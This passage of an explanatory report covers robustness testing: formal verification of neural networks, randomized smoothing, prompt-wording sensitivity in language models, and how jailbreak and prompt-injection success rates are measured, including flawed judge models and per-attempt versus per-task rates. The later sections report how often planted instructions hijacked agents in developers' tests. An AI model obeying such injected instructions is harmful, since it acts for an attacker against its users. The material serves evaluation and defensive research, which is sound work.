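2. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so h2 is in [0, 0.4].
3. The lowest possible y combines the lowest h2 with the highest h1, which gives 0 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1. The highest is 0.4 − 0 + 0.1 = 0.5.

The result, y in [−0.1, 0.5], is inconclusive because it includes negative values. The true minimum over the allowed inputs is 0.1, reached for example at x1 = x2 = 0.4. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound because it treats h1 and h2 as independent, even though they depend on the same inputs, and so combines extremes that cannot occur together. Here, h1 reaches 0.2 only when x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4, and h2 is then 0.2 rather than 0. In a deep network this error recurs at every layer, and the intervals can become too wide to prove anything.

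### Tighter bounds and branch-and-bound

A linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Over the range from −0.2 to 0.2, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line 0.5z + 0.1, so h1 is at most 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.1. The other neuron needs no approximation, because x1 + x2 − 0.8 is never negative. Substituting both into the formula for y gives

y ≥ (x1 + x2 − 0.8) − (0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.1) + 0.1 = 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.8

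The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0.4, where it equals 0. This closes half the gap between −0.1 and the true minimum, but it still does not show that y is above zero.

Branch-and-bound finishes the job by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one. Here the natural split is on the sign of x1 − x2:

- If x1 ≤ x2, then h1 = 0 and y = x1 + x2 − 0.7, which is at least 0.1.
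- If x1 ≥ x2, then h1 = x1 − x2 and y = 2x2 − 0.7, which is also at least 0.1.

Both cases are safe, so the property holds. Splitting the inputs also proves it. If the verifier cuts the range of x1 into four equal strips, plain interval arithmetic gives y ≥ 0.05 on each. This is practical with two inputs, but cutting the range of each of the stop sign's 150,528 colour values once would create 2^150,528 boxes. For large image networks, verifiers therefore mostly split on neurons.

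Splitting on a ReLU whose input could have either sign doubles the number of possible cases, so 30 such neurons allow about a billion cases and 300 allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A good verifier never checks most of them, because it drops a branch as soon as a quickly computed bound proves it safe and stops when it finds a counterexample. But a larger network has more neurons to split, and a larger perturbation budget leaves more of them with inputs of uncertain sign. Melis and colleagues point out that computing the exact minimum is NP-hard, so no known method avoids this growth in the worst case.

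### The 2026 verification competition

Tool developers compare their verifiers every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), most recently in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and a main track of 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions. Each question concerns one property of one network over one region and has a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8 teams competed on 16 main benchmarks the year before.

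The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxations with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 questions (93.8%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Questions | Proved | Counterexamples | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
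| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

Verification tools have made real progress on the collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 neurons each. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, some questions took days to settle and the runs on others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

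However, the overall 93.8% is a poor guide to how well a verifier will work on a new network. Almost a third of the questions concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and the participants voted on which benchmarks to include. Even SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then tries linear bounds without branching, settled 46% of the questions.

The number of parameters does not predict difficulty well either. The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller than VGG-16, yet far more questions about them remained unresolved. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the designers of the transformer benchmark had removed the easy images, while some of the VGG-16 questions allow only one pixel to change. Even so, VGG-16 is a 2014 design, and current language models are many times larger.

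The road-sign benchmark comes closest to the stop-sign example. Its networks are binarised, so they store most weights as +1 or −1 to save memory and power. The largest correctly classifies 96% of unaltered German signs. The benchmark has 45 questions, covering three photographs per network at five ℓ∞ budgets. The tools found counterexamples for up to 36 of them, and no tool proved robustness for any of the rest.

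Verifiers can also find failures that attacks miss. SoundnessBench, another of the benchmarks, includes counterexamples that its designers hid from attacks such as PGD. SuperSimple's PGD search found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

A proof is unreliable if the verifier has a bug. Ladner and colleagues count 1,135 incorrect results across eight tools in the main track. Agate, a new tool, produced 955 of them, and its developer attributes these to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and α,β-CROWN had one, on SoundnessBench. Vibecheck, which placed second, had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

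These totals include both false alarms, where a counterexample is invalid or missing, and false proofs, where a tool declares an unsafe network safe. Anyone can detect a false alarm by running the network, but nothing in the output reveals that a proof is false. Because the published counts combine the two errors, they don't show how often the tools issue false proofs.

The competition can catch a false proof only if some tool produces a valid counterexample or the designers knew the answer in advance. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Nobody found a counterexample to any of them, so the organisers gave ACT full marks. The proofs may all be right, but ACT had given 10 incorrect results on other benchmarks. The benchmark's designers had filtered out most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that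 it may not expose unsound verifiers.

A more reliable solution is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a small, separate program can check it. The competition's organisers describe this as a longer-term goal. Until then, it is sensible to run two independently written verifiers on the same question, though this will not catch an error that both share.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids the layer-by-layer analysis altogether, and so works with networks of any size or design. It turns an ordinary network f into a new classifier g. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise to it many times, runs f on every noisy copy, and returns the most common label:

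g(x) = the label c with the highest Pr( f(x + η) = c ), with η drawn from Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far this vote can be trusted. If f gives the winning label to at least a share p of the noisy copies, and p is above one half, then g returns the same label for every changed image within an ℓ2 distance of

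R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

At σ = 0.25, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.32, and 99% gives 0.58.

The proof asks how much damage a change δ could do to the vote. Shifting the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all networks that give the winning label a share p before the shift, the one that loses most has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖2/σ )

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖2 is below σΦ⁻¹(p). This is the flat-boundary formula again, but for g it gives a guarantee instead of an estimate, because a flat boundary is the worst case. The guarantee belongs to g alone, and f without the noise may be as fragile as ever.

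Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new copies and count how many receive that label.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

Suppose all 100,000 copies of the stop sign receive the right label. The lower bound on p is then 0.001 to the power of 1/100,000, or 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of this number is 3.81, and with σ = 0.25 the certified radius is about 0.95. No image can have a larger certified radius at these settings, even if f gives the same label to every possible input. Ten times as many samples would raise the limit only to 1.09.

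The 99.9% confidence level means that, for each image, random sampling has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a radius within which g's answer can change. A test on 10,000 images could therefore include up to ten false certificates on average. A tester can make this number much smaller by raising the confidence level, which shrinks the radius only slightly.

A larger σ allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. The table gives the 2019 results for a smoothed ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet photographs.

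| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at a radius of 1.0, and 19% at 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at a radius of 3.0 |

Later methods improved on these figures. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) cites a 2020 method that added adversarial training to smoothing and reached 45% at a radius of 1.0 and 28% at 2.0.

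### The gap between proofs and attacks

Networks with ordinary or adversarial training are usually hard to verify, so researchers who want proofs train for them. Certified training adds the result of interval bound propagation to the loss. In the toy network, this would penalise the worst-case lead of −0.1 and push the weights towards values for which the interval bound is above zero. Current methods mix this term with an adversarial one:

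loss = (1 − α) · (loss on an attacked image) + α · (loss from the interval bounds)

where α sets the balance. In the version by Melis and colleagues, the first term rewards the network for responding to an attacked image as an adversarially trained "teacher" network responds to the clean one. Oddly, crude intervals work better in training than tighter linear relaxations. One explanation they cite is that tighter bounds make the loss harder to optimise.

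Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained with certified training. Each result comes from running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The share of images that were either certified or undecided is the highest robust accuracy each network could have, if all other images count as failures.

| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Highest possible robust accuracy |
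|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

For a single network, the lower bound on robust accuracy from proofs and the upper bound from counterexamples can be very close. At 8/255, the standard CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy is between 35.5% and 36.8%. At 2/255, the gaps are wide enough that the wide network could be more robust than the standard one, despite its lower certified accuracy.

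The gap is much larger between the best networks of each kind. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best attack-measured accuracy in the July 2026 tests by Scionis and colleagues was 67.8%, which is 32 percentage points above the best certified accuracy in the table. Better verifiers could not close this gap for the certified networks, because their clean accuracy is only about 57%. Most of the gap comes from the accuracy lost by training a network to be provable. The true robust accuracy of the network that scored 67.8% is unknown, because current verifiers can rarely determine whether predictions are robust in networks that were not trained for proofs.

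The 32 points probably overstate the difference somewhat, because the table includes no Lipschitz-based networks, whose design limits how fast their output can change with the input. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) regards these networks as the clear leaders in certified accuracy at this budget.

On ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, the 2019 smoothed network had a certified accuracy of 12%, while one network in the 2026 attack tests had a measured accuracy of 15.5% under attack. The figures are close, but the two networks are unrelated, and neither is necessarily the best of its kind.

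### Whether the proved region matches real threats

Like all norm-bounded tests, proofs over a small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 ball do not cover stickers or fog, which fall outside the ball. The balls for smoothing are very small. A change with an ℓ2 norm of 0.95, spread evenly over the stop-sign photograph, moves each colour value by about 0.6 of a brightness step. The common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows 13 times as much.

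Verification needs only a mathematical description of the region, which does not have to be defined by a norm. One VNN-COMP benchmark places a generative model in front of a digit classifier and lets the verifier vary the model's settings for shear, which slants the digit. Several tools settled all 72 questions, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. The proofs cover only slanted digits that the generative model can produce, so their relevance to real digits depends on how realistic the generated ones are.

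Another benchmark covers camera movement in indoor scenes. The best tools settled 99 of its 100 questions, but its designers give a hundredth of a millimetre as an example of the movements covered, and a robot's camera will shake far more than that.

Proofs are more convincing when the inputs are few and have a physical meaning. The collision-avoidance networks take five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can state a requirement that covers a whole range of encounters instead of only small changes to one example. By contrast, there is no agreed formula for the set of all photographs that show a stop sign, and ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard on formal methods for neural networks, does not provide one.

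### Whether the proof covers the deployed network

Many verifiers treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but computers round after nearly every step. The rounding can vary with the processor, the software version and even the order of additions. A network running on a computer could therefore violate a property that a verifier has correctly proved for the exact version.

This problem has arisen in VNN-COMP. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the input limits, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules allow no violation of the input limits, and the organisers check the output with fixed software versions. Ladner and colleagues concede that inputs very close to the boundary may still fall on the other side of it on another machine.

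The usual way to guard against rounding errors is to require a margin. In the toy network, a proof that y is at least 0.1 easily holds despite rounding errors of about one part in ten million. Deep networks accumulate more error, and a network compressed to 8-bit numbers for a cheap chip is effectively a different network that needs its own proof. Some tools account for rounding directly, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for Lipschitz-based proofs, using small networks such as a digit classifier with eight layers of 128 neurons.

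This objection applies less to smoothing. The theorem by Cohen and colleagues holds for any function f, so rounding inside the network does not invalidate the guarantee if the tester samples the same compiled version that will run in the car. However, the theorem assumes Gaussian noise, which a computer can only approximate.

### What proofs cost

The smoothed ResNet-50 correctly classifies 67% of clean images at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.0, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Unless attacks are common, a road-sign classifier that loses nine percentage points of clean accuracy in exchange for protection against small ℓ2 perturbations may well be less safe overall.

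Smoothing also takes time. On a graphics card from 2018, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, so the 500 test photographs took about 15 hours. Classifying an image without computing a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies. That is still too slow for a camera that takes ten images a second, although newer hardware would help. With so few copies, g also abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can make g abstain by pushing the vote towards a tie, without changing its true answer.

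Faster versions of randomized smoothing exist. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small and cheap computer, using 10,000 samples in its main test there, compared with 100,000 on a more powerful device. The most accurate methods are slower because they add diffusion models, which are large image generators. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* claims that its method runs 9 to 12 times faster than these, but its certified accuracy on ImageNet is lower.

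Complete verification also takes a lot of computation, but most of the time goes to the hardest images. For the six networks with certified training, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs reached the 1,000-second limit. Those runs alone would take about 35 days one after another and still leave all of those images undecided. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes a cluster used for similar work, in which each machine has four Nvidia H100 processors and two terabytes of memory. The images in all of this work were at most 64×64 pixels.

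## Tests of language models

Testers have no agreed way to measure the size of a change to text. They can count the letters or words changed in a prompt (the text a language model receives), but the count is a poor guide to meaning. Adding "not" to an instruction reverses it. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) points out that two prompts can also share no words and still convey the same message. Testers therefore have to check that each change to a prompt leaves the correct answer the same. Images don't need this check after a change of 8/255 in brightness, which will not turn a stop sign into a different sign.

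A language model's answers are also harder to score than a classifier's labels, which are either right or wrong. The model can answer a question or refuse a request in many ways, and someone has to decide which answers count as failures. Because a test can produce thousands of answers, testers usually use another language model, called a judge, to score them. The judge's mistakes affect the measured robustness.

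### Harmless changes to a prompt

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes experiments from 2024 in which accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023, scored 45 points higher with its best prompt than with its worst.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested the common assumption that larger and newer models would grow out of this. They altered questions from eight standard benchmarks in four ways:

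- Word-level changes, such as typos, extra spaces, and words split or run together.
- Padding, which puts spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the prompt.
- Added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase.
- Paraphrases, which they had another language model, GPT-4o, write.

A change counted as harmless if it kept the correct answer the same and removed nothing needed to reach it. A judge model checked 100 examples for each combination of benchmark and change, and three experts checked 35 for the changes most likely to damage the meaning. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases.

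The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the most damaging change of each kind cost, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
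| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding lowered the larger models' scores much less than the smallest model's, but typos and spacing lowered them only slightly less. These figures probably overstate the usual effect, because the lowest of several noisy scores is often low partly by chance. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by about two points. Both commercial models date from 2025, and GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.5, step-by-step reasoning reduced the average loss from three word-level changes only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

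Real users make several mistakes at once, and the effects can add up. Some pairs of input changes reduced the MMLU accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by up to about 45%, far more than either change did alone.

The table may understate how much paraphrasing lowers accuracy because a language model wrote the paraphrases. It may have reworded the questions in the kind of language that other models handle best, which a hurried person would not do. In *Promptception* (2025), a simple change of phrasing shifted the accuracy of commercial models on questions about images by up to 15%. Telling Gemini 1.5 Pro to act as a careless student reduced its accuracy by 40%, but this drop should not count against its robustness because a model that follows the instruction should do worse.

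*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) found that, in two model families, larger models were more sensitive to changes in the first half of a prompt and smaller ones to changes in the second half. A test that alters only the opening words could therefore favour the smaller models.

Romanou and colleagues found that a single harmless change to the input altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed the ranking most. They ran each test only once, so some swaps between closely matched models may be due to chance. Even so, a lead of a point or two on a benchmark with one fixed wording is weak evidence that the leading model is better.

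Romanou and colleagues also calculated a brittleness score, the share of the variance in a model's results that comes from wording. Suppose a model answers ten questions, each in many versions. It always gets six right and two wrong, and gets the other two right in half the versions. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so the variance of its right-or-wrong results is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A question that it gets right in a share p of the versions has a variance of p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for the two unstable questions and zero for the other eight, or 0.05 on average. The brittleness score is therefore 0.05/0.21, or 24%.

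Most of the open models scored around 50%, and the commercial ones scored above 25%. These scores are hard to interpret because they measure a share rather than an amount. A model that always gets 98 of 100 questions right and answers the other two inconsistently would also score about 50%, despite being right 99% of the time. A model that guessed at random would score about 100%, even though the wording had no effect on its answers. The drop in accuracy is easier to interpret.

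### When the judge is wrong

The judge matters even more in attack tests. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model give help its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that someone plants in an email, document or web page so that a model reading it will obey. The attack success rate is the share of attempts or tasks in which the model did what the attacker wanted.

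Let α be the rate that a perfect judge would find. A real judge flags some share of the harmful answers, its true positive rate (TPR), and also some share of the harmless ones, its false positive rate (FPR). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the measured rate is then, on average,

measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

In one example, models A and B both give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. If the judge catches 76% of A's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, A's measured rate is 46%. If those shares are 90% and 30% for B, its measured rate is 60%. To correct the results, the tester therefore needs both of the judge's error rates for each model, not just its overall accuracy.

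Those error rates can be very high. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on answers that four open models gave under attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. The human labellers saw only answers that another judge had already flagged, which removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so judges would do much better on a model's ordinary output. But an attack success rate counts exactly these flagged answers, and people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 (22%) harmful. The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.

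The proposed correction multiplies the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. In one case, the attack with the highest measured rate had the lowest after correction. That attack relied on a very large number of attempts, which gives a judge more chances to wrongly flag an answer. The correction doesn't count harmful answers that the judge missed, so it can make a model look safer than it is.

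*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. In *MultiBreak* (2026), success rates for the same models differed by about 30% between two recent judges.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that people rated 136 of 300 answers unsafe and that GPT-4o, acting as the judge, rated 150 unsafe. The totals are close, but people and the judge may have objected to different answers.

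### Attempts and tasks

An attacker who writes a web page can usually put anything on it, so a limit on the size of the change makes little sense. Testers limit the number of attempts instead, and they report success in three ways:

- The per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeed.
- The per-task rate is the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded.
- The rate within k attempts is the per-task rate when the attacker gets exactly k attempts at each task.

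If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the rate within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt on any task has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker given 100 attempts per task is expected to succeed on 63% of tasks. Now suppose that half the tasks have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half have none. The average per-attempt rate is still 1%, but the attacker is expected to succeed on 87% of the vulnerable tasks and none of the others, or 43% of all tasks.

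The best measure of attack success depends on how the attacker operates. If someone plants a malicious instruction on a page that 10,000 AI agents visit, a success rate of 1% per attempt means about 100 hijacked agents. For someone who repeatedly attacks the same company's agent, a better measure is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Published results are well below what the simple formula predicts. The table compares its predictions with prompt-injection results for three models. The Claude Opus 4.5 results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Claude Opus 4.6 results from the news site VentureBeat, and the GPT-5.6 Sol results from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

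| Model | One attempt | Attempts (k) | Measured within k | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |

The likely reason is that some tasks are much harder to attack than others. If attempts are independent, these differences can only lower the success rate within k attempts for a given average per-attempt rate. An attacker who learns from each failure could raise it above the formula's value. Testers therefore can't calculate the rate within k attempts from the per-attempt rate, and have to measure it at the k they care about.

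Averages over attempts can also hide where the failures are. In one of Anthropic's tests, attackers made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios in which Claude Opus 5 operated a computer, and 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. All of these successes, about 15, came from a single scenario, so the success rate there was about 7.5%. No attempt succeeded in the other 13 scenarios, but by the 3/n rule, the success rate in any one of them could still be as high as 1.5% per attempt.

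Two settings of the same model can rank differently depending on whether the measure is the share of attempts that succeed or the number of scenarios with at least one success. When Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned before acting in this test, 7.14% of attempts succeeded, in 7 of the 14 scenarios. Without reasoning, 6.21% succeeded, in 9 scenarios.

### Why published rates are hard to compare

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and both measure it accurately. They describe an earlier comparison of two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the 89% rate had 392 attempts at each request and needed only one to work, while the other had a single attempt. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98%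 of the time, so the comparison shows very little about which method is better.

In one test without a jailbreak, researchers submitted 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, and the model complied at least once with 83% of them. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had a reported rate of 88% on the same model, with a slightly different judge. Much of the published methods' apparent effectiveness may therefore come from the number of attempts. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and current models may refuse more consistently, but the same comparison would be a sensible check on any new method.

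Some of that 83% probably doesn't reflect safety failures either. The 160 requests include a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable policy. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly allowed.

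Tests also vary in how much effort the attacker makes. Some use a fixed set of known attacks, which newer models may have learned to resist. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its earlier models score worse on one such test because the prompts were designed to break them. Anthropic warns that fixed attack sets can create a false sense of security, and cites a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues in which stronger adaptive attacks got past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

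Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to define the threat model before they report a rate. It should specify which requests are in scope, what counts as success, and what the attacker may do. They also recommend reporting the judge's error rates for each model and each attack method. These details seem like the minimum, since the formulas for judge error and for k attempts can't be used without them.

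### Malicious instructions in documents and web pages

Developers now publish fairly detailed results on prompt injection in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives the number of scenarios and attempts, along with per-attempt and per-scenario rates. The table shows the results for models that reasoned before acting.

| Setting | Scenarios × attempts | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5 with safeguards |
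|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 × 200 | 7.03%, in 23 scenarios | 0.56%, in 13 scenarios | 0.18%, in 4 scenarios |
| Operating a computer | 14 × 200 | 7.14%, in 7 scenarios | 0.54%, in 1 scenario | 0.25%, in 1 scenario |
| Using a browser | 129 × 10 | 31.5%, in 81 scenarios | 3.70%, in 11 scenarios | 0%, in 0 scenarios |

The safeguards are separate programs that look for malicious text in what the model reads and, in the browser test, also block dangerous actions. The browser test avoids unreliable judges by having a program in each environment check whether the injection worked.

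The improvement over Claude Opus 4.8 is large in all three settings. But the 0.56% rate in coding understates the risk from a persistent attacker, who still succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. A good result in one setting also doesn't carry over to another. When Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, was tested without safeguards, 0.82% of attempts succeeded when it was operating a computer and 29.7% succeeded in the browser.

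The zero in the last row needs the same caution as a noise test without failures. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of everything a browser agent might encounter, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of scenarios vulnerable to an attacker who gets ten attempts. Anthropic selected the scenarios, so this bound is only a rough guide.

Anthropic describes its threat model as deliberately permissive, because the attacker can practise on the test scenarios and try many times, which real attackers usually can't. That description fits the computer test, but in the coding test the attacker had practised on an earlier set of models, so attacks tuned to Claude Opus 5 might have done better.

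OpenAI reports that the share of attacks that failed in its own tests, which hide instructions in outside content, rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold reduction. OpenAI also uses the automated attacker behind these tests in training, so the results may overstate the newer model's robustness.

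The improvement was smaller in an outside test by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks from its public competitions against both models, and the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic published results from an earlier version of the same Gray Swan benchmark, also within 15 attempts. Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0%, and the best model from another company, Muse Spark, had 16.5%. The 2.0% is not directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 8.5%, because results for the same model differ by more than that between the two reports. GPT-5.6 Sol has a rate of 20.0% in Anthropic's results and 27.0% in OpenAI's, a larger gap than the 6.5 points between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The newer version adds attacks from a later competition, and the two companies may also have tested Sol with different settings.

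The choice of attacks can reverse a ranking. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI tested the three versions of GPT-5.6 with hidden instructions, which succeeded on 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, making Luna the hardest to attack. In the Gray Swan results that Anthropic published, the success rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna, making Luna the easiest to attack.

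## Physical trials and records from deployed systems

In most of the tests described so far, the testers altered the inputs themselves. A deployed system must handle scenes, cameras and patients that nobody chose for a test. Laboratory results only loosely predict how well it will do so, and they can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Commercial breast-screening software missed about a third of the known cancers in images from one make of X-ray machine, while stickers that had often fooled sign detectors in published experiments mostly failed against production cars.

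### Photographs that nobody altered

A natural distribution shift is a difference between training and test images that comes from how people collected them rather than from later editing. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether robustness to simulated changes carries over to natural ones. They ran 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. One of their main test sets was ImageNetV2, a reproduction of the original ImageNet test set with new photographs. People classify both sets about equally well, but networks make more errors on the new one.

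A network with higher clean accuracy usually does better on the new photographs too, so the comparison has to allow for that. Suppose one network falls from 80% on the old photographs to 75% on the new ones, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the new photographs, but it has lost far more. Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β to 78 ordinary networks, which predicts accuracy on the new set from accuracy on the old one. They then defined effective robustness as

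ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the network's accuracies on the old and new sets. A network with ρ = 0 does as well on the new photographs as an ordinary network of the same clean accuracy.

Among networks with special training or extra data, robustness to simulated changes was a poor predictor of ρ on ImageNetV2, which is a network's accuracy there beyond what its accuracy on the original test set predicts. The correlation with ρ was 0.24 for image corruptions, including those in ImageNet-C, and −0.05 for PGD attacks, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. A developer who improved a network's handling of simulated fog and blur could therefore expect little benefit on new photographs. Some individual corruptions, such as Gaussian blur, predicted ρ better than the average over corruptions did, but training on blurred images still didn't help much.

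Training on far more images sometimes helped a little. The best such network, which used 300 million additional images, reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points, but another network trained on the same collection showed no such improvement.

Adversarial training helped with neighbouring video frames, which people can barely tell apart and which therefore come closest to small perturbations. On one set of videos, adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points more accurate than expected from their clean accuracy. But the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than an ordinary ResNet-50, because the training had lowered their clean accuracy so much. Adversarial training helped most clearly on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, where one adversarially trained network was 5.7 points more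 accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

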